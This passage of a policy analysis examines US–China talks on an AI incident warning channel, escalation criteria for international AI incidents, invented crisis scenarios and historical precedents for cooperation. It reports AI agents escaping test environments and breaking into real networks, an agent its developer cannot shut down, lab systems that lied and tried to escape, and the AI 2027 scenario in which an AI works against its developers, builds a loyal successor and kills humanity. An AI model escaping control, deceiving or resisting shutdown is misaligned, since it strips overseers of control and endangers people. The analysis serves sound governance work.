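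The journalist had a point about the text, but China gave up nothing by accepting it, because two governments can agree to warn each other and still pursue their own plans at the UN. According to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026), Guo also described the dialogue as part of building a stable relationship with the United States. That relationship probably mattered more to Beijing than the exact scope of the talks.

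Xi sounded more worried about AI than Trump did. Before the summit, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and he claimed that China agreed. At the White House, Xi said the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

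### Did the November round take place?

Bessent had said in September that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months to discuss AI risks and the channel. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked when the meeting would take place and whether senior officials would attend. Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* reports that Mao referred the question to the responsible Chinese department, without naming it.

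Bessent gave more detail on 10 November, saying that the two countries would use the Shenzhen dialogue to share testing methods and create a direct alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as saying that it should also "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". A week later, the governments still had not announced a date for the dialogue separate from the leaders' summit.

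Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November. Brazil's Jornal do Comércio reported that day, in *Xi pede cooperação dos EUA para manter IA sob controle humano* (2026), that the channel's details were due for discussion. The published results seem to include no such details. The Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. American officials described the results in interviews before the White House published an account. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails". He also told Fox News that both leaders wanted moderate safety regulations, though he would oppose any that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value", according to Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*.

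The only public date for the dialogue seems to be 27 November. UDN reported that both sides had confirmed a round for that day and were preparing it within their trade consultations. Neither government appears to have announced the round by early December, so it is unclear whether it took place. The officials may have met quietly, postponed the meeting, or decided that the leaders' conversation on 19 November was the exchange they had promised.

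China announced other meetings that month. The agriculture group of the Board of Trade met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, and China's Commerce Ministry described the talks the next day, according to *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (News, 2026). China could easily have published a similar notice about AI talks. A postponement therefore seems somewhat more likely than a quiet meeting, but the lack of an announcement is weak evidence, especially on a subject that touches national security.

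### What a working channel needs

Bessent has described the channel as a way for either government to tell the other quickly about a serious incident involving its own models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public documents do not name the channel's staff, define a reportable incident or set out what should happen after an alert.

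To warn each other of AI incidents, the two governments must first learn of them. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would need systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. Australia learned of the Medicare breach after twelve weeks. If Washington took that long to learn of an escaped agent, its warning would reach Beijing too late to stop the damage.

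Some Chinese experts would accept such a duty. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* reports that Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, suggested treating AI like civil aviation, with safety standards and mandatory incident reports. He was speaking at a forum in Hong Kong around the beginning of December, where he also opposed the American companies' calls to slow development. His proposal does not commit the Chinese government.

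The governments also have to agree on how serious an incident must be to require a warning. Triolo thinks one likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The Medicare breach would meet Triolo's standard but probably not Chan's, since OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had accessed individual patients' records. The American proposal of September covered threats to national security, so it might exclude even some attacks on hospitals.

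A low threshold could produce too many warnings. According to Huxiu, CLTR, a British research organisation, counted 306 cases of AI getting out of control in July 2026. Many of these must have been minor, and few would have spread between the two countries. Officials who receive trivial alerts every week will soon stop reading them carefully. A high threshold leaves more to the sender's judgement. Huxiu says the unresolved question is who decides what counts as a serious threat, and that China does not want the United States to control the definition.

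Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. Treating the two separately might help, because a government can admit an accident at a company without admitting that it did anything wrong. After an attack, the government would first have to establish who was behind it, and it might be protecting the culprit. Sisson thinks the leaders should hear quickly about incidents that affect nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure.

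It also matters who receives the warnings. In 1995 Norway warned the Russian foreign ministry about its research rocket, but the radar crews still raised an alarm. Triolo suggests that technical staff in existing AI safety bodies or new regulators should handle the line. Finance officials can negotiate an agreement, but they are badly placed to read the logs of a hacked network at short notice. In September, according to Huxiu, Bessent was leading for the United States, but China had not made clear who would run its end.

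The two militaries already have a working group on crisis communication and prevention, which held its fourth meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). An AI channel could copy its procedures, though companies might hesitate to report to anything that looked like a military office.

Protecting secrets is probably the hardest requirement, and Triolo thinks whether the channel lasts would depend on it. A detailed warning could reveal what an American or Chinese agent can do, which flaw it exploited and how its developer monitors it. Chan expects the governments to begin with technical information that isn't sensitive. That could still include the time of the intrusion, the internet addresses the agent used and the accounts to block.

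### An agent in a hospital network

Suppose an American company is testing how well an AI agent finds flaws in software. A configuration error lets the agent reach the internet, where it enters the network of a hospital in Chengdu and disables the system that stores patients' scans. The hospital notices on Monday, but the company doesn't find the traffic in its logs until Thursday.

| Step | What should happen | What public documents leave undefined |
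|---|---|---|
| Discovery | The company investigates and stops the agent | Whether companies must look for such escapes, and how quickly |
| Report at home | The company informs the American government | Which agency, by what deadline, with what penalty for silence |
| Attribution | Experts confirm that the agent was the company's | How certain they must be before the government sends a warning |
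| Threshold | Officials decide that the incident is serious | What "serious" means and who decides |
| Warning | Washington sends a message to Beijing | Who sends it, who receives it, which facts it must contain |
| Local alert | Chinese officials tell the hospital what to block | How soon, and whether they may use the information for anything else |
| Response | Both governments treat the event as an accident | What each should do after an alert, and whether it may retaliate |

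The dangerous period in this example is from Monday to Thursday. Chinese officials know that something has attacked a hospital, and they may well trace the traffic to American servers. They would want to ask Washington whether it was responsible. But Bessent described only a government's warning about its own models, and it is unclear whether a victim could also use the channel to ask questions. The delay is realistic, since OpenAI did not trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents until nine days after it began.

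The hospital might have restored its systems from backups before a warning arrived, but the warning could still be useful because Beijing would learn from it that nobody had intended the attack. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that the two countries lack shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond. A technical event could therefore look like an attack.

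However, a government that had attacked the hospital deliberately could send the same message. China would have more reason to believe the message if the Americans included the agent's instructions and the record of its actions, but these are what the company and the US government would most want to keep secret. The governments might reduce the problem by agreeing beforehand on a short set of records that would show that an incident was an accident without exposing the model. Nobody seems to have publicly proposed such a set.

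There is another gap when the model is Chinese and the target is American. Anyone can download some Chinese models and run them without the developer's knowledge. If a gang in a third country used one to attack a hospital in Ohio, the Chinese government might not know, and it is unclear whether the attack would count as an incident involving China's model.

### Why the two governments agreed

Bessent's statements are the best evidence that the breaches contributed to the agreement. He told CNBC before the summit that he wanted an understanding with China on the main AI risks. He named agents that run out of control and non-state actors, including those operating in cyberspace, according to Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. In the same interview, he blamed OpenAI's management, rather than the agents, for the attack on Hugging Face, and said the laboratories could slow down whenever they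 wanted. Bessent, the American negotiator, therefore cited both malfunction and malicious use as reasons for the talks. The Chinese statements on the agreement refer only to incidents in general.

Trade diplomacy is the main rival explanation for the agreement. Bessent and He usually negotiate about tariffs, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes their AI talks as part of consultations on economic and trade issues. A trade truce was then due to expire on 10 November, and Bessent would not say whether the two sides had agreed to extend it. They later extended it to 10 January 2027. Both governments had good reason to make the summit look productive, and a channel with no rules required few concessions. According to Huxiu, China's list of eight results also covered drug control and pandas.

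Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows. He argues that China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which makes any limits hard to negotiate. On this view, the rivalry kept the agreement narrow, whatever prompted the two countries to make it.

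A third possible cause is an AI error that nearly led to a military operation. In spring 2026, during the conflict between the United States and Iran, an American intelligence analyst used a chatbot to process information about a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The resulting report said the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft took off and special forces prepared to board the ship, until a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. Huxiu attributes this account to a CNN story of 18 September that relied on four sources. The Pentagon declined to comment, and the Chinese Foreign Ministry said it was not familiar with the matter.

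Neither government has linked this near miss to the channel, as Huxiu acknowledges. Huxiu still suggests that one led to the other, because the talks in New York began two days after CNN's story. But reporters were already asking about forthcoming AI talks on 7 September, so the story cannot have prompted the talks. American officials knew about the error months earlier and may have had it in mind. The case also fits the channel poorly, since Bessent spoke of rogue agents and non-state actors, while the chatbot had given its own user false information. It would be a better argument for the understanding on human involvement in military decisions.

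The Geneva talks of 2024 took place before any known breach by an AI agent and led to no warning channel. In 2026, after the breaches, the governments agreed on one. This suggests that the breaches mattered, but other things had also changed. Trump and Xi had already met once that year and expected to meet twice more, so their officials constantly needed results to announce.

Trade diplomacy explains well why the governments wanted an agreement and why they reached it in September, but not why they chose a system for reporting incidents rather than another exchange of views. The breaches probably account for that choice, at least on the American side. China's reasons are harder to judge, but the agreement gave it regular access to American officials on a subject from which Washington usually tries to exclude it.

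### Chip rules and the charge against Chinese models

The rivalry continued throughout. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres in other countries. Sellers now need licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, although companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, the rule took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. China's Commerce Ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures.

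The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Bessent's department was therefore restricting China's access to computing power while he was preparing to discuss AI safety with China. Greer had already said that chip controls were not on the agenda for the September talks. Keeping chip controls separate from AI safety probably made the agreement possible, as separating the hotline from disarmament did in 1963. But China may link the two subjects if it decides to retaliate.

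The United States was also organising other countries. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026) reported on 15 November that nine governments had agreed to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China. The brief report, which relies on the Financial Times, does not name the partners. The agreement is separate from the Paris Declaration, which nine governments also signed. It is cooperation on AI security in a sense, but it aims to protect the participants from China, whereas the notification channel is meant to protect both the United States and China from accidents.

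After Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that "any SI-based attack that you see comes from these, the Chinese models". This is wrong as a general statement, because American models carried out the best-known breaches of the summer, including the one he had blamed on OpenAI's management two months earlier. He may have meant attacks by criminals, who have good reason to use models they can download and run without supervision. Some misuse of Chinese models would also be expected because they are very popular. Huxiu reports that they handled about three times as much text as American models on OpenRouter, a platform through which developers use many companies' models.

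Bessent relied for protection on American laboratories' lead, which he called "our shield", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026). A government that trusts mainly in its lead will probably see a rival's warnings as a minor addition to its security. It may also be reluctant to explain how its own models fail.

None of this had ended the contacts by late November. Xi received Trump warmly on the day the chip rule took effect, and the agriculture talks went ahead four days later. The older military talks are a less encouraging precedent, because they stopped for twenty months after a single political visit to Taiwan. Triolo thinks an incident channel could remain useful when tensions rise. That is more likely if it has permanent staff and equipment, like the teletype line that Moscow and Washington used in 1967. If it is only an agenda item for the next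 trade meeting, the first serious dispute over chips or Taiwan could end it.

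## Imagined crises and what they are meant to prepare

Neither Washington nor Beijing has published rules for using their notification channel, and no known incident has tested it. Anyone who wants to prepare for something worse than the breaches of 2026 has to work with invented crises. These range from single sentences to detailed stories and games in which players act as governments.

### Three crises and a treaty drafted in advance

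In March 2026, Wilkinson and colleagues named three crises that might end the deadlock over AI rules. In one, AI failures spread through financial markets and freeze them. In another, autonomous weapons act in a way that governments consider unacceptable and provoke a deadly response. In the third, a model fails in a way that shows people had less control over it than they assumed.

The paper does not specify which countries each crisis would hit or whose system would be to blame, though both are important. A market freeze would probably hurt the United States and China at the same time, which the paper considers the most promising situation for a broad agreement. An autonomous weapon usually belongs to one state and hits another, so the victim would probably treat a malfunction as an attack. A loss of control could resemble either case, depending on where the model came from and what it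 damaged.

The paper's main recommendation is to draft agreements before a crisis, so that diplomats do not have to start from nothing. Its example is an American-led proposal to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of cooling gases, under the Montreal Protocol. The draft was ready years before governments agreed on the Kigali Amendment in 2016. An AI treaty drafted this way would have fixed core duties and optional parts to suit the crisis, and would use existing means of enforcement where possible.

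The Chernobyl conventions support this advice, since their drafters took much of the text from the IAEA's guidelines. But Wilkinson and colleagues also say that states must agree on the key obligations, and roughly on compliance, when they write the first draft, and the United States and China disagree about both. The paper's answer is that governments can show support in quiet times without committing money, and can leave enforcement and limits on sovereignty until later. This would make a draft easier to write, but governments would have to settle the hardest questions during a crisis, when they have the least time. In 1986 they largely avoided those questions, and nobody verifies compliance with the treaties they adopted. The Kigali negotiators could also amend a treaty that both the United States and China had joined, whereas the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which opened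 for signature in 2024, does not include China.

Several of the other recommendations don't need a treaty. AI safety institutes would get a formal role in emergencies, and teams of experts from allied institutes would help diagnose an incident. Governments would prepare emergency powers that take effect under predefined conditions, such as the power to demand data from a company or temporarily restrict a system. Courts would be able to check these powers. Allies would investigate an incident's cause together so they could publish a shared account.

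Developers would build in two kinds of safeguard. A circuit breaker interrupts a model when its output meets a dangerous condition, for example when the model is about to solve the main technical problem in a chemical attack. A kill switch shuts the system down or pauses it. Eight months after the paper, the companies that signed the Paris Declaration promised shutdown mechanisms, though they did not credit the paper in the declaration.

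Wilkinson and colleagues call their approach "second-best" because they would rather governments agreed before anything went wrong, but they don't think that is realistic at present.

### The two endings of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, is a much more detailed scenario. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and a Chinese rival that is only a few months behind. In autumn 2027 OpenBrain's researchers find evidence that their newest system, Agent-4, is working against them, and the news leaks. A small committee of company leaders and officials has to decide whether to keep using it, and the story has two endings from that point.

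In the "race" ending, the committee keeps Agent-4 in use because it fears losing the lead to China. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to itself, and the government comes to rely on that successor. The United States and China eventually sign a deal, but their AI systems have negotiated it to serve the AIs' own interests. The humans believe they have ended an arms race, and the AI later kills them.

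In the "slowdown" ending, the committee restricts Agent-4, and OpenBrain brings in outside researchers and returns to systems whose reasoning people can read. The American government pools the computing power of other companies, which makes the delay possible. By the time it negotiates with China in 2028, it has an AI adviser it can trust, but China's system secretly betrays the Chinese government during the talks in return for resources.

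Both endings therefore contain a deal between the United States and China. They differ in whether the Americans still control the system that advises them, which depends on the committee's decision months earlier. Both evidently carry the same warning that a frightening and public discovery would not be enough to change course, because fear of the rival could outweigh it.

Both outcomes are invented, however, so the story is no evidence that a slowdown would lead to a better deal. Such a scenario can show that a series of events is conceivable and expose a step that nobody has planned for, but it cannot show how likely the events are. Detail can mislead, because it makes a story more convincing even though every added event makes the whole sequence less probable.

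### What crisis exercises add

In an exercise, participants make some of the decisions instead of the designer. In the role-playing game Intelligence Rising, they act as governments and AI companies while the technology advances. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew on the experience of people who had run 43 games over four years. Players often reached international agreements, but these often came under strain, and unexpected crises could dramatically change the course of a game.

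These games are somewhat better evidence than a story by a single group of writers, because different players kept running into similar problems. But the evidence still rests on the facilitators' impressions, and the players risked nothing, since they would not have to explain giving up a technological lead to voters or generals. The designers also decide which crises can occur, and they may miss the one that matters, as the negotiators of the 1971 nuclear agreement did.

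Wilkinson and colleagues recommend such exercises mainly as practice, including practice in explaining a crisis to the public. An exercise can be useful even if its scenario is improbable, for example when an official discovers that nobody has a Chinese counterpart's telephone number.

### When one country's incident becomes everyone's

The plans above assume that somebody recognises an international crisis in time. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, propose eight criteria for recognising one. They chose these from 27 candidates drawn from AI laws, incident databases and the rules of fields such as health, finance and nuclear safety. An assessor goes through the criteria in order to decide whether to escalate the incident internationally, send an alert, or take no international action.

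The assessor first asks whether AI helped to cause the incident and whether the system is within the scope of the rules. The next criterion calls for immediate escalation, even without confirmed harm, in any of three situations:

- an AI has given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a dangerous model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, have left the developer's control and nobody has confirmed that they are contained;
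- the developer cannot confirm that it is able to correct the system or shut it down.

World Health Organization rules provide a precedent, since a government must report any case of smallpox, however mild.

If none of the three applies, the assessor asks whether the incident belongs to a pattern and whether the harm reaches level 4 ("severe") or 5 ("catastrophic") on a five-level scale. The remaining criteria cover harm that crosses borders, permanent damage that affects other countries, and near misses. A near miss leads to an alert if it could have been severe and the same failure could affect other developers or countries.

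Gomez and colleagues left out intent because it is rarely clear in the first hours and does not affect whether other countries need to know. This is especially sensible for rivals, because a government could pass on a warning without first deciding whether the event was malicious use or a malfunction, and so without accusing anyone.

To test the criteria, they walked through ten documented incidents and then varied the facts, for example the number of countries affected.

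| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate | Espionage with Claude Code; sexual images made with Grok; psychological harm among chatbot users; a Russian influence campaign; Russian disinformation planted in AI training data |
| Alert | An exposed database of AI agents' accounts; an agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work |
| No international action | An alleged ricin plot with no confirmed AI role; Israeli military targeting systems; OpenAI's alleged failure to report a user who later carried out a school shooting |

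Oddly, the test discarded the case of the targeting systems because of an exclusion for military uses, even though the proposed criteria exclude no field. Many existing laws, including the EU's AI Act, contain such an exclusion. If governments also applied one to warnings, the autonomous-weapons crisis that Chatham House imagines might never count as an AI incident.

Ten cases are too few to show that the criteria work in general, and Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might judge the cases differently. All ten were already public when the test was run, so the exercise could find rules that misclassify an incident but could not measure how many incidents go unnoticed.

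### How an incident can stay hidden

Incidents can go unreported if the definition of an incident requires harm that the person with the evidence cannot see. A developer may know that someone has stolen its model but be unable to find out what the thief does with it, while a hospital can see the damage but has no way to see the theft. If the developer has to report only confirmed harm, it may never have to report anything, and it has the least reason to do so voluntarily.

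Other incidents are missed because nobody assesses them together. No single image made with Grok would reach level 4, but thousands of them might. Gomez and colleagues therefore propose assessing incidents together if they occur within about 30 days and share a technical cause, such as the same model. They allow 60 days for similar patterns of use and 90 for similar behaviour in different models.

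The breaches of 2026 show how late reporting could defeat this rule. An OpenAI agent entered Australia's Medicare portal on 18 June, 23 days before other OpenAI agents began attacking Hugging Face. If the two breaches shared a technical cause, they belong in the same 30-day group. But the Australian government did not learn of the Medicare breach until September, so it could not have connected the two in July.

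Some harms have no starting point. OpenAI disclosed that roughly 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors such as signs of psychosis or suicidal thoughts. There was no event to report, and the severity scales have no adequate category for psychological harm. In other cases, developers have no data. Gomez and Machado note in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that some state-run influence campaigns left no signal in any developer's systems. Intelligence agencies and journalists found them.

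Legal wording can also cause delays. The AI Act counts certain infringements of fundamental rights as serious incidents, but an engineer working overnight cannot easily tell whether such an infringement has occurred. Gomez and colleagues want regulators to agree in advance on measurable criteria to use instead.

Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, suggests a different definition of an incident for the United States. Before releasing a frontier model, a company would write down why the model does not threaten national security. Any event that weakens a claim in that document would be an incident, and the company would have to tell the government within 24 hours of discovering it. A company that had claimed its agents could not leave a test environment would have to report the first escape, even if it did no damage. However, the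 proposal covers models in public use, and the breaches of 2026 happened largely in companies' own tests. Ortega says the same method could in principle cover internal use.

### A week without power

Suppose an AI agent escapes from an American company's test on a Monday. On Wednesday the company finds that it cannot shut the agent down. On Friday the agent disables the power grids of four countries, and restoring them takes a week. An assessor would stop at the first criterion that requires escalation, but the later events show what would happen if somebody missed it.

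| Criterion | In this case | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI as a cause | The company has the evidence; the grid operators see only failing controls | Continue, even if confidence is low |
| 2. Scope | Nothing excluded | Continue |
| 3. Immediate triggers | The company cannot confirm a shutdown | Escalate on Wednesday |
| 4. Pattern | Perhaps earlier, smaller intrusions by the same model | Assess them together |
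| 5. Severity | Major infrastructure failure, probably deaths | Escalate on Friday |
| 6. Spread | Harm in more than one country | Escalate on Friday |
| 7. Permanent damage | Deaths, possibly ruined equipment | Escalate if it affects other countries |
| 8. Near miss | Only if someone had stopped the agent in time | Alert |

This clearly meets the criteria for an international crisis. The criteria are useful in practice because grid operators could use the two days between Wednesday and Friday to disconnect vulnerable controls or put more staff on duty. The operators lose those two days if the company keeps quiet while it looks for the agent.

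Existing law would not reliably help them. The AI Act's definition covers "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, and a lawyer could argue that a grid that works again after a week was not irreversibly disrupted. Any deaths would count, but only after Friday. California's SB 53, a law on frontier models, treats a loss of control as a critical incident if it causes death or injury, which would also be too late. The law applies earlier only if a model deceives its developer to subvert controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Whether the company had to report on Wednesday might therefore depend on how the agent got out.

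Without a report from the company, the assessment could fail at the first criterion. If investigators wrongly concluded with reasonable confidence that AI had played no part, they would stop treating the case as an AI incident. They might look for a hostile state instead, and four governments without electricity would be under great pressure to name one. Gomez and colleagues also recognise that escalating on weak evidence could cause alarm and make people trust later warnings less.

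The seventh criterion is how much of the damage is permanent. Gomez and colleagues express this as a number from 0 (everything can be restored) to 1 (nothing can), and estimate it separately for stopping the harm, regaining control, repairing the technology and restoring society. Early on, assessors would use the worst plausible value. If the company could never regain control of the agent, the values for repairing the technology and restoring society would also be 1, even if power had returned. This seems right, because an agent still at large could attack the grids again.

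Chatham House's proposed measures would help only in some versions of this scenario. A kill switch works if the agent still runs on the company's computers, but probably not if it has copied itself elsewhere. A team from allied institutes could help if the four countries were all allies, but if one were China, somebody would have to decide during the blackout whether to let Chinese experts see an American model's logs. A treaty drafted in advance would be useful after the blackout but could not restore power.

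### Would a warning shot come in time?

A week-long blackout might well be a warning shot. Wilkinson and colleagues think such a crisis could end the deadlock, though they do not expect good rules to follow automatically. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), are much more doubtful. In an online supplement to the book, *Will there be warning shots?*, they answer "Maybe" and advise against relying on one.

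They argue that warnings are likely to be ambiguous. By August 2025, when they were writing, AI systems had already lied and tried to escape in laboratory tests, and the response was "a collective shrug". People could excuse each case, for example because the set-up was artificial or the behaviour was rare. A slightly more capable attempt then no longer seems new, and people may stay calm until one succeeds.

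The events of 2026 count partly against this. Governments reacted when agents broke into real companies, and the heads of leading laboratories called for slower development. Yudkowsky and Soares might have expected a smaller reaction, but the resulting declarations are not binding and fall far short of the halt they want.

Their second argument depends on their beliefs about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They think such a system would not make a clumsy first attempt that people could survive and learn from. A survivable disaster would therefore come from a weaker system, and people might draw the wrong lesson. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for instance, companies could blame bad users and say they needed to build better AI quickly for defence. Someone who expects AI to become dangerous gradually, with failures that grow in size, has less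 reason to accept this argument. Past cases cannot easily settle the disagreement, because no reactor or computer worm could work out for itself how to avoid being noticed.

Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that AI developers can learn from failures as other engineers do. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA could trace the probable causes to particular wires and materials. When an AI misbehaves, they say, its developer retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what went wrong inside it. This is only partly true of the recent breaches. Anthropic identified a configuration error, and METR could use the messages of the agents at Hugging Face to reconstruct much of what they did. But developers can close a route to the internet without learning why the agents took it.

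Even a clear shock may lead to little action or to the wrong action. COVID-19 could have prompted a global ban on experiments that make viruses more dangerous, since researchers could not rule out a laboratory accident as its origin. No such ban followed, and the subject became more political. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which was largely unrelated to the attacks, partly because some officials already wanted to. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a shock helps whoever has a plan ready, which is close to Kingdon's view of policy windows and to the advice from Chatham House.

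The two sides therefore agree that governments should prepare now, but they disagree about what to prepare. Chatham House wants institutions and draft agreements that could serve many kinds of AI policy, and it takes no position on how strict the rules should be. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop frontier development without waiting for a disaster. If they are right about superintelligence, a system of incident reports could work as intended during every smaller crisis and still fail to prevent the last one. If they are wrong, the reports and hotlines may be most of what governments need, and a halt would give up large benefits. The Paris Declaration followed the more modest course and set no limit on how capable a model may become.

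## What moved rivals toward joint measures

Chatham House wants governments to have draft agreements and institutions ready before the next crisis. Whether that would bring rivals together depends on what led them to cooperate in earlier cases. In the table below, the rivals are the United States and the Soviet Union until 1986, and the United States and China afterwards. "Both exposed" means a similar event could hurt either rival in future, even if the listed event hurt only one or neither.

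| Case | Harm across borders | Clear attribution | Ready institution | Ready draft | Both exposed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | None, though war was close | Not in doubt | Disarmament talks | Yes | Yes | Hotline |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Almost none | Yes | IAEA | Only the model texts of 1967 | Yes | No treaty |
| NORAD alarms, 1979–80 | None | Yes | Hotline and 1971 agreement | No | Yes | American repairs only |
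| Chernobyl, 1986 | Yes | Yes | IAEA | Yes | Yes | Two binding conventions |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Little | Yes | IAEA | No | Yes | Non-binding action plan |
| WannaCry, 2017 | Yes | Only after seven months | UN group, busy with other questions | No | Yes | Nothing between rivals |
| ChatGPT, 2022–23 | None | No harm to attribute | Partly | Early principles | Yes | Bletchley Declaration |
| Espionage with Claude Code, 2025 | Yes | Disputed | No | No | Partly | Nothing known |
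| Grok images, 2025–26 | Yes | Yes | In the EU | In the EU | Little; China blocks X | EU ban, separate national action |
| Claude Mythos, 2026 | None | No harm to attribute | FSB and G7 | No | Yes | Information sharing, mostly among allies |
| Agent breaches, 2026: declarations | Limited | Yes | Partly | Voluntary commitments | Yes | Non-binding texts without either rival |
| Agent breaches, 2026: US–China talks | Limited | Yes | Trade talks | Only Cold War models | Yes | Notification channel |

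### How well the proposed conditions fit

Five conditions might explain why some incidents lead to international agreements: an institution that can convene governments, clear attribution, harm across borders, aligned political interests, and a solution that governments can adopt quickly. Chernobyl met all five. Governments also had a suitable institution and a clear culprit after Three Mile Island, the NORAD alarms and Fukushima, but none of these led to a treaty. Harm across borders preceded the 1986 conventions, but governments failed to agree after WannaCry, which also caused such harm, and they agreed to the hotline and the Bletchley Declaration without it.

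Whether a draft already existed fits the results better. The hotline and the Chernobyl conventions grew out of existing proposals, and the EU added its ban on sexual deepfakes to a bill it was already considering. Governments had no suitable text after the NORAD alarms, Fukushima or WannaCry. Kingdon's account predicts this pattern. However, a draft may partly reflect existing interest, because officials tend to write drafts on subjects their governments already care about. A draft is also not enough by itself, since the IAEA's 1967 model texts were available at the time of the Three Mile Island accident.

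Rivals joined the same measure only when both were exposed, but in several cases both were exposed and still did not join one. Exposure therefore looks more like a requirement than a cause.

Matching political interests are the hardest condition to test, because the usual evidence for them is the agreement itself. A fair test would be based on relations before the agreement. In September 2026 the United States and China were in dispute over chips and hacking, which few people would have called a favourable moment, but they still agreed on a channel.

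Wilkinson and colleagues propose four factors: how people frame the incident, who has legitimate authority to act, what established routes exist for turning decisions into action, and whether the main players' incentives match. The third and fourth largely repeat the conditions about institutions and political interests, but framing adds something new. Brezhnev described the false alarm of 1979 as a danger to both countries, but the Carter administration took his letter as propaganda, and the two countries lost a good opening for talks.

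Authority explains responses within a country better than it explains agreements between rivals. In an emergency, a regulator or central bank can override objections at home, as British cyber officials did in a small way after WannaCry, but nobody has such authority over both the United States and China.

The paper also argues that crises that hit all major powers equally offer the best chance of comprehensive rules. The cases support this only weakly. WannaCry spread at random and had victims on every side, yet the rivals agreed on nothing. Chernobyl was followed by agreement, even though it hurt the Soviet Union far more than the United States, and in 1986 both had reason to fear another accident. Equal fear of another event may therefore matter more than how evenly the damage was spread.

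The two rows on the agent breaches are the most instructive because the same incidents led to different results. Both governments stayed out of the declarations but accepted a narrow channel for warnings. None of the five columns explains this difference, which depends on what other governments were asking the rivals to give up.

These conclusions are tentative. With only a dozen cases, a determined analyst could find almost any pattern, and whoever fills in the table already knows how each case ended, which may influence the entries. The table also excludes agreements that did not follow an incident, such as the nuclear accidents agreement of 1971.

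### The financial crisis and COVID-19 as checks

The financial crisis of 2007–08 supports most of the conditions. It began in the American mortgage market, wiped out more than $2 trillion in assets worldwide and froze credit in many countries at once. Governments made the G20 their main forum for economic policy and replaced the Financial Stability Forum with the stronger Financial Stability Board. Regulators agreed on the Basel III rules, which require banks to hold more capital and which both the United States and China follow. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, the response succeeded because the harm was symmetric, the causes were clear, institutions already existed and authority was concentrated. The harm was somewhat less symmetric than this suggests, since China suffered more from lost exports than from failing banks. Poorer countries were also hurt but had little say in the new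 rules. AI may not follow the same course, because no government expected to gain a decisive advantage from another country's banking collapse, whereas a government that pauses AI development may well expect its rival to gain one.

COVID-19 is strong evidence that a shared threat is not enough to make governments cooperate. It officially killed more than 7 million people, and estimates of excess deaths range from 19.2 million to 36.3 million. Every country was exposed, and the World Health Organization (WHO) had existed for decades. But governments disputed the origin of the virus and competed for vaccines, experts lost public trust, and the WHO had no enforcement power. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that the pandemic led to few or no lasting international arrangements. That is slightly harsh, because WHO members adopted a Pandemic Agreement in 2025, though it took more than three years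 to negotiate, does not include the United States and leaves important commitments vague. The much smaller SARS outbreak of 2003 had led governments to strengthen their reporting duties within two years. A larger disaster can evidently produce less cooperation than a smaller one if it gives governments more reasons to blame each other.

### A game between two states

A simple game with hypothetical numbers can illustrate why rivals exposed to the same danger may keep racing.

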